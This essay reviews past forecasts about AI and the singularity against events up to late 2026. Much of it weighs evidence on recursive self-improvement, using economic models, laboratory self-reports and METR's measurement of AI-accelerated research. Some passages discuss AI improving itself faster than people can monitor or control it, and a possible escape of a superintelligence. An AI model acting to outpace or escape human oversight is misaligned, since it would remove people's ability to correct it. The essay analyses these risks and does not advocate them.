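| Marcus: deep learning is only one part of an intelligent machine | General intelligence needs other techniques for causes and logic | Larger networks manage without them | Undecided, though weaker |

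Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is a sharper test, since it depends on whether a computer passes a Turing test by the end of 2029. Armstrong and Sotala cite his Turing-test forecast as one that needs no interpretation. But the bet and the forecast in the table could have different outcomes. A program might fool the judges for two hours and still be unable to run a research project, or it might do most office work better than people and fail the test because it answered too well.

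Musk's comment is harder to judge because it can be read in two ways. The natural reading is that he expected something seriously dangerous to happen within five years, or by November 2024 at the latest. No digital superintelligence of the kind he described had escaped by then. Trouble that came later would make him less wrong than somebody who said "centuries", but it would still fall outside the limit he set with "at most". However, he wrote only that "the risk" lay within five years, and a risk can exist without anything happening. If that is all he meant, his sentence could never have turned out false, and he told his readers very little.

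Allen and Greaves had relied partly on the brittleness of AI programs, which was real in 2011 but a poor guide to today's language models. Building those models did not require understanding the brain. But the "complexity brake" they described, in which research gets harder as it advances, could still slow AI directly rather than through neuroscience, and economists have since tried to measure that growing difficulty.

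Ng had mixed a claim about timing with one about whether work on the problem could be useful. In 2015 he said that he did not know how to work on it productively. By April 2026 people could do productive work on it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and got measurable results. It is still debatable whether anyone could have done equally useful work in 2015, before such models existed. Ng's timing estimate of "perhaps hundreds or thousands of years" looks less plausible now that the companies building the systems discuss loss of control as a practical problem, though they could also be wrong.

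Marcus had objected that deep networks had no obvious way to represent causes. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* describes a possible counterexample. After a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers. Claude changed one setting at a time until it isolated the one responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. People find causes the same way, by intervening instead of watching for correlations. But this is a single success, chosen by the company that sells the model, and Marcus could reply that Claude was using other software, which is the kind of combination he had recommended. His claim will remain undecided as long as people disagree about what counts as part of the network.

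### Very capable is not the same as self-improving

None of these scores is much evidence for or against Good's intelligence explosion, because a machine might do every office job in the world and contribute nothing to the design of its successor. It is also possible that a machine with no use outside a computer laboratory could improve itself very quickly.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish several ideas that people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output helps to improve the system, which has been true of computers for decades. AI research becomes automatable when AI can make improvements as good as human researchers' at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI progress keeps speeding up without more staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They use "intelligence explosion"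 only for the case in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an explosion. They disagree because each further improvement may be harder to find.

Their simplest model of the loop uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps researchers to find it. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

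a + (b × c) > 1

where a is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, b is the effect of AI capability on discovery, and c is the effect of better algorithms on capability. Take a = 0.4, b = 0.1 and c = 5 (invented numbers). The total is 0.9, so AI speeds up research a good deal, but growth still slows down unless people keep adding researchers and chips. If b rises to 0.14, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates by itself. The two situations would look very similar from outside.

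The term a in this formula represents something like the complexity brake. Economists have found that a is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which means that steady growth takes ever more research effort. Estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1. Allen and Greaves were therefore right that research gets harder, but they could not have known how large b × c would become, since it was close to zero in 2011.

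Cunningham and colleagues then made the calculation with what data they could find. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark tests into one score, and found that each one-point improvement in a model must make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. To estimate the actual gain, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The most recent Claude model in their calculation scored 16 points more than one from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), below the 15% threshold, which would have required a more than ninefold gain.

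So the loop was apparently not self-sustaining, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would widen the shortfall. But 9% is an average over a year or more. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the average would be the same, but the recent rate would be 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect has been growing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown. If effort has grown twice as fast, as might be the case now that laboratories use so much more computing power for AI coding, the threshold roughly doubles.

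*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), from the same month, offers a second model, which distinguishes fast progress from a runaway loop. It uses a "reproduction number", like the one for epidemics, to measure how much further improvement each improvement brings about in the next round of development. With a value of 0.6, a gain of 10 units leads to further gains of 6, 3.6 and so on, and the total levels off at 25, two and a half times the original gain. With a value of 1.1, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and they keep growing without limit, although the growth looks unremarkable for several rounds. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that a runaway loop has begun, and one can begin before anybody notices progress speeding up.

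### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic has published more about this than most companies. It reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code being added to the company's software. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a test of making a training program run faster, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

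In the supervision experiment, two human researchers spent about a week recovering 23% of the gap between a weakly supervised model and a well-trained one. Claude agents recovered 97%, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

People are still better at choosing what to work on. Anthropic tested this using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course. In April 2026, its best model proposed a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for its best model in November 2025. Because the moments were all human mistakes and another copy of Claude judged the proposals, the improvement between models is more informative than the 64%.

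Anthropic concludes that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. It also argues that most progress comes from hard work, which AI can increasingly supply, and that paradigm-shifting ideas come years apart. Armstrong and Sotala called forecasts of this kind "grind" predictions, and held that they are only as good as the argument that no new insight is needed. By that standard Anthropic's case is incomplete, because it admits that it is unclear whether current methods can produce good research judgement.

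Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic made this announcement in September 2026. But none of the work counted as fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026), which also reported that the investor Ben Horowitz said four conditions for models to build improved successors remained unmet.

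Staff surveys are weak evidence for any of this. METR (2026), a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that the company's employee survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. People tend to overestimate how much time a tool saves when they enjoy using it.

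METR then made its own measurements. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave the group access to internal data, including scores of unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported the study's main finding, published on 5 November, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) gave the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though this estimate was very uncertain, and did not think that growth in computing power explained the speed-up. If 80% is right and the pace is now 1.9 times what it was a year earlier, it would have been about 1.2 times without AI's help.

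This is the best outside evidence so far that the feedback loop is real, and it wasn't available when Cunningham and colleagues wrote. It isn't wholly independent of their work, since Cunningham is at METR. But a laboratory that doubles its speed and then stays there has had a one-time gain. In a runaway loop, the AI's own contribution would have to keep raising the speed, and one comparison between two periods can't establish that. METR found that researchers were still using Claude mainly as an assistant, but saw signs that autonomous contributions might soon matter more.

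The measurement also has problems that METR itself points out. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on research as a whole. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing it would help others go faster, and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. His reason is fair, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

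By October, some Anthropic employees were claiming in informal polls that the latest model made them up to twelve times as fast. If true, that would be about enough for a self-sustaining loop, by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. I wouldn't take the claim at face value, both for the reasons METR gave in May and because these were the highest answers.

Forecasts about the loop still differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 on whether effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and people with a strong forecasting record gave it 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These forecasts conflict less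 than they appear to, because a system could build its successor on its own while a wait for chips kept the growth rate from tripling.

### Who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton told Markoff in 2012 that researchers only had to keep making deep networks bigger and faster. He seems never to have given up that opinion, but he changed his view of where it led. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. By November 2026 he was warning that the US Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, and he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He had been unusually right about the method, which is a reason to listen to his warnings but doesn't show that he can predict extinction.

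Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, also became much more worried. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Musk signed it too, as did Marcus, who had said for a decade that people overrated deep learning. Signing was consistent with that view, since people can want a pause because a technology is too unreliable as well as because it is too powerful.

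Yann LeCun, who had blamed hype for the field's earlier collapses, hardly changed his view. On 22 November 2026, Musk announced on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. LeCun answered that there were still no cars that could drive themselves everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reported. Ng had made the same kind of argument about translation in 2015.

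The argument about driving is a good one against Musk's use of the word, because driving is one of the fields that count if superintelligence means surpassing people in nearly every field. It is a much weaker argument against self-improvement, because a machine could write training code without being able to drive.

Musk compared AI to a demon in 2014, but in an interview on 7 November 2026 he promised that superintelligence would more than satisfy every human need, with very high incomes for everyone and better medical care than the best available today, according to Soha's *Tỷ phú Elon Musk khẳng định AI sẽ bùng nổ quy mô*, a Vietnamese news report. Diamandis made similar promises in 2012. Musk now owns an AI company, so he gains from such promises, though he had already invested in DeepMind when he gave his earlier warnings. His announcement also put the arrival of superintelligence two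 years after the latest date he had forecast.

### "Singularity" as a description of the present

Between 2011 and 2015, Google and Microsoft rarely used the word "singularity". Company heads now use it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, titled a June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", and on a podcast on 25 July 2026 he said we were more or less in the singularity. Musk agreed on 31 July, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had described an early form of it in May. *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026), a Chinese report from 凤凰网, collected the three remarks.

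The same report defined the singularity as the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can monitor and control it. It attributed the idea to Kurzweil in 2005, although loss of control was Good's worry and not part of Kurzweil's definition. El Cronista defined the singularity as AI far surpassing people and accelerating technology. Readers who see that Altman and Musk agree that the singularity has begun can't tell which definition the two men mean. Altman's evidence was that AI could already automate 30–40% of the work people do. If true, that would be an enormous economic change, but it would not require any machine to improve itself.

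Dominican Republic Post's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* (2026) began by summarizing the film *Transcendence*, which Hawking and his co-authors had also begun with twelve years earlier. In November, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) collected six people's views "on the Singularity", including Altman's and Kurzweil's.

Musk wrote his November post during an argument about mathematics. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous unsolved problems. Common Dreams noted that nobody had yet verified it. If the proof holds, it will be extraordinary evidence of capability but little evidence of a runaway loop, because AI research also depends on slow and expensive experiments. Cunningham and colleagues expect any rapid acceleration to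 appear first in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and think that messier fields could lag well behind.

"Superintelligence" has spread even further and lost more of its meaning. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote in November that it "is arriving", by which he meant a self-improving system far beyond the best human minds. Common Dreams had to explain that Wang was not using the word as President Trump does, for artificial intelligence in general. In the same week, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on artificial superintelligence. A law would have to define the word, because her ban would cover even spam filters if it used the president's sense, but might not cover anything that exists if it used Bostrom's.

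### Whether the evidence of 2012 justified an early date

If a machine reaches the human level in 2029, as Kurzweil forecast, that will be only weak evidence that the people who saw the singularity in a quiz show or a picture of a cat had understood something the sceptics missed. Anyone who used the traditional range of 15 to 25 years in 2012 was predicting a date between 2027 and 2037. If human-level AI arrives in 2032, somebody who has said "in twenty years" every year since 1950 will have been exactly right in 2012, after 62 wrong forecasts.

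It is better to judge a forecast by how much new results should have changed its author's confidence. Suppose someone in 2011 gave human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within twenty years, and results like those of 2012 were twice as likely if it was going to arrive by then as if it was not. The odds would go from 1:4 to 2:4, raising the chance from 20% to 33%. These numbers are invented, but a factor much larger than two would be hard to defend, because progress had stalled after earlier impressive demonstrations, such as machine translation in 1954.

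The reasons behind a forecast also matter. Kurzweil expected researchers to get the software by working out how the brain does it, but they built today's systems by other means. His hardware trend may still deserve some credit, since those systems need enormous amounts of computing power. Hinton and Ng made claims that didn't depend on a date for human-level AI. Hinton's claim that deep learning would keep improving with size had much better support at the time, because the experiments of 2012 tested it directly and found that networks with more layers and weights made fewer errors. Ng doubted that researchers had the right algorithm yet, and he had a point, because the Transformer was still five years away.

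In 2012, most experts did not foresee how much neural networks would achieve. Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and let respondents choose more than one. Neural networks were chosen by 40% and cognitive science by 48%. The respondents answered in the months after the cat network and Markoff's front-page article, so they could have taken both into account.

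The results of 2012 offered almost no evidence that self-improving machines were near. No system in the news that year wrote software or ran an experiment. Before February 2025, Claude still wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's new code.
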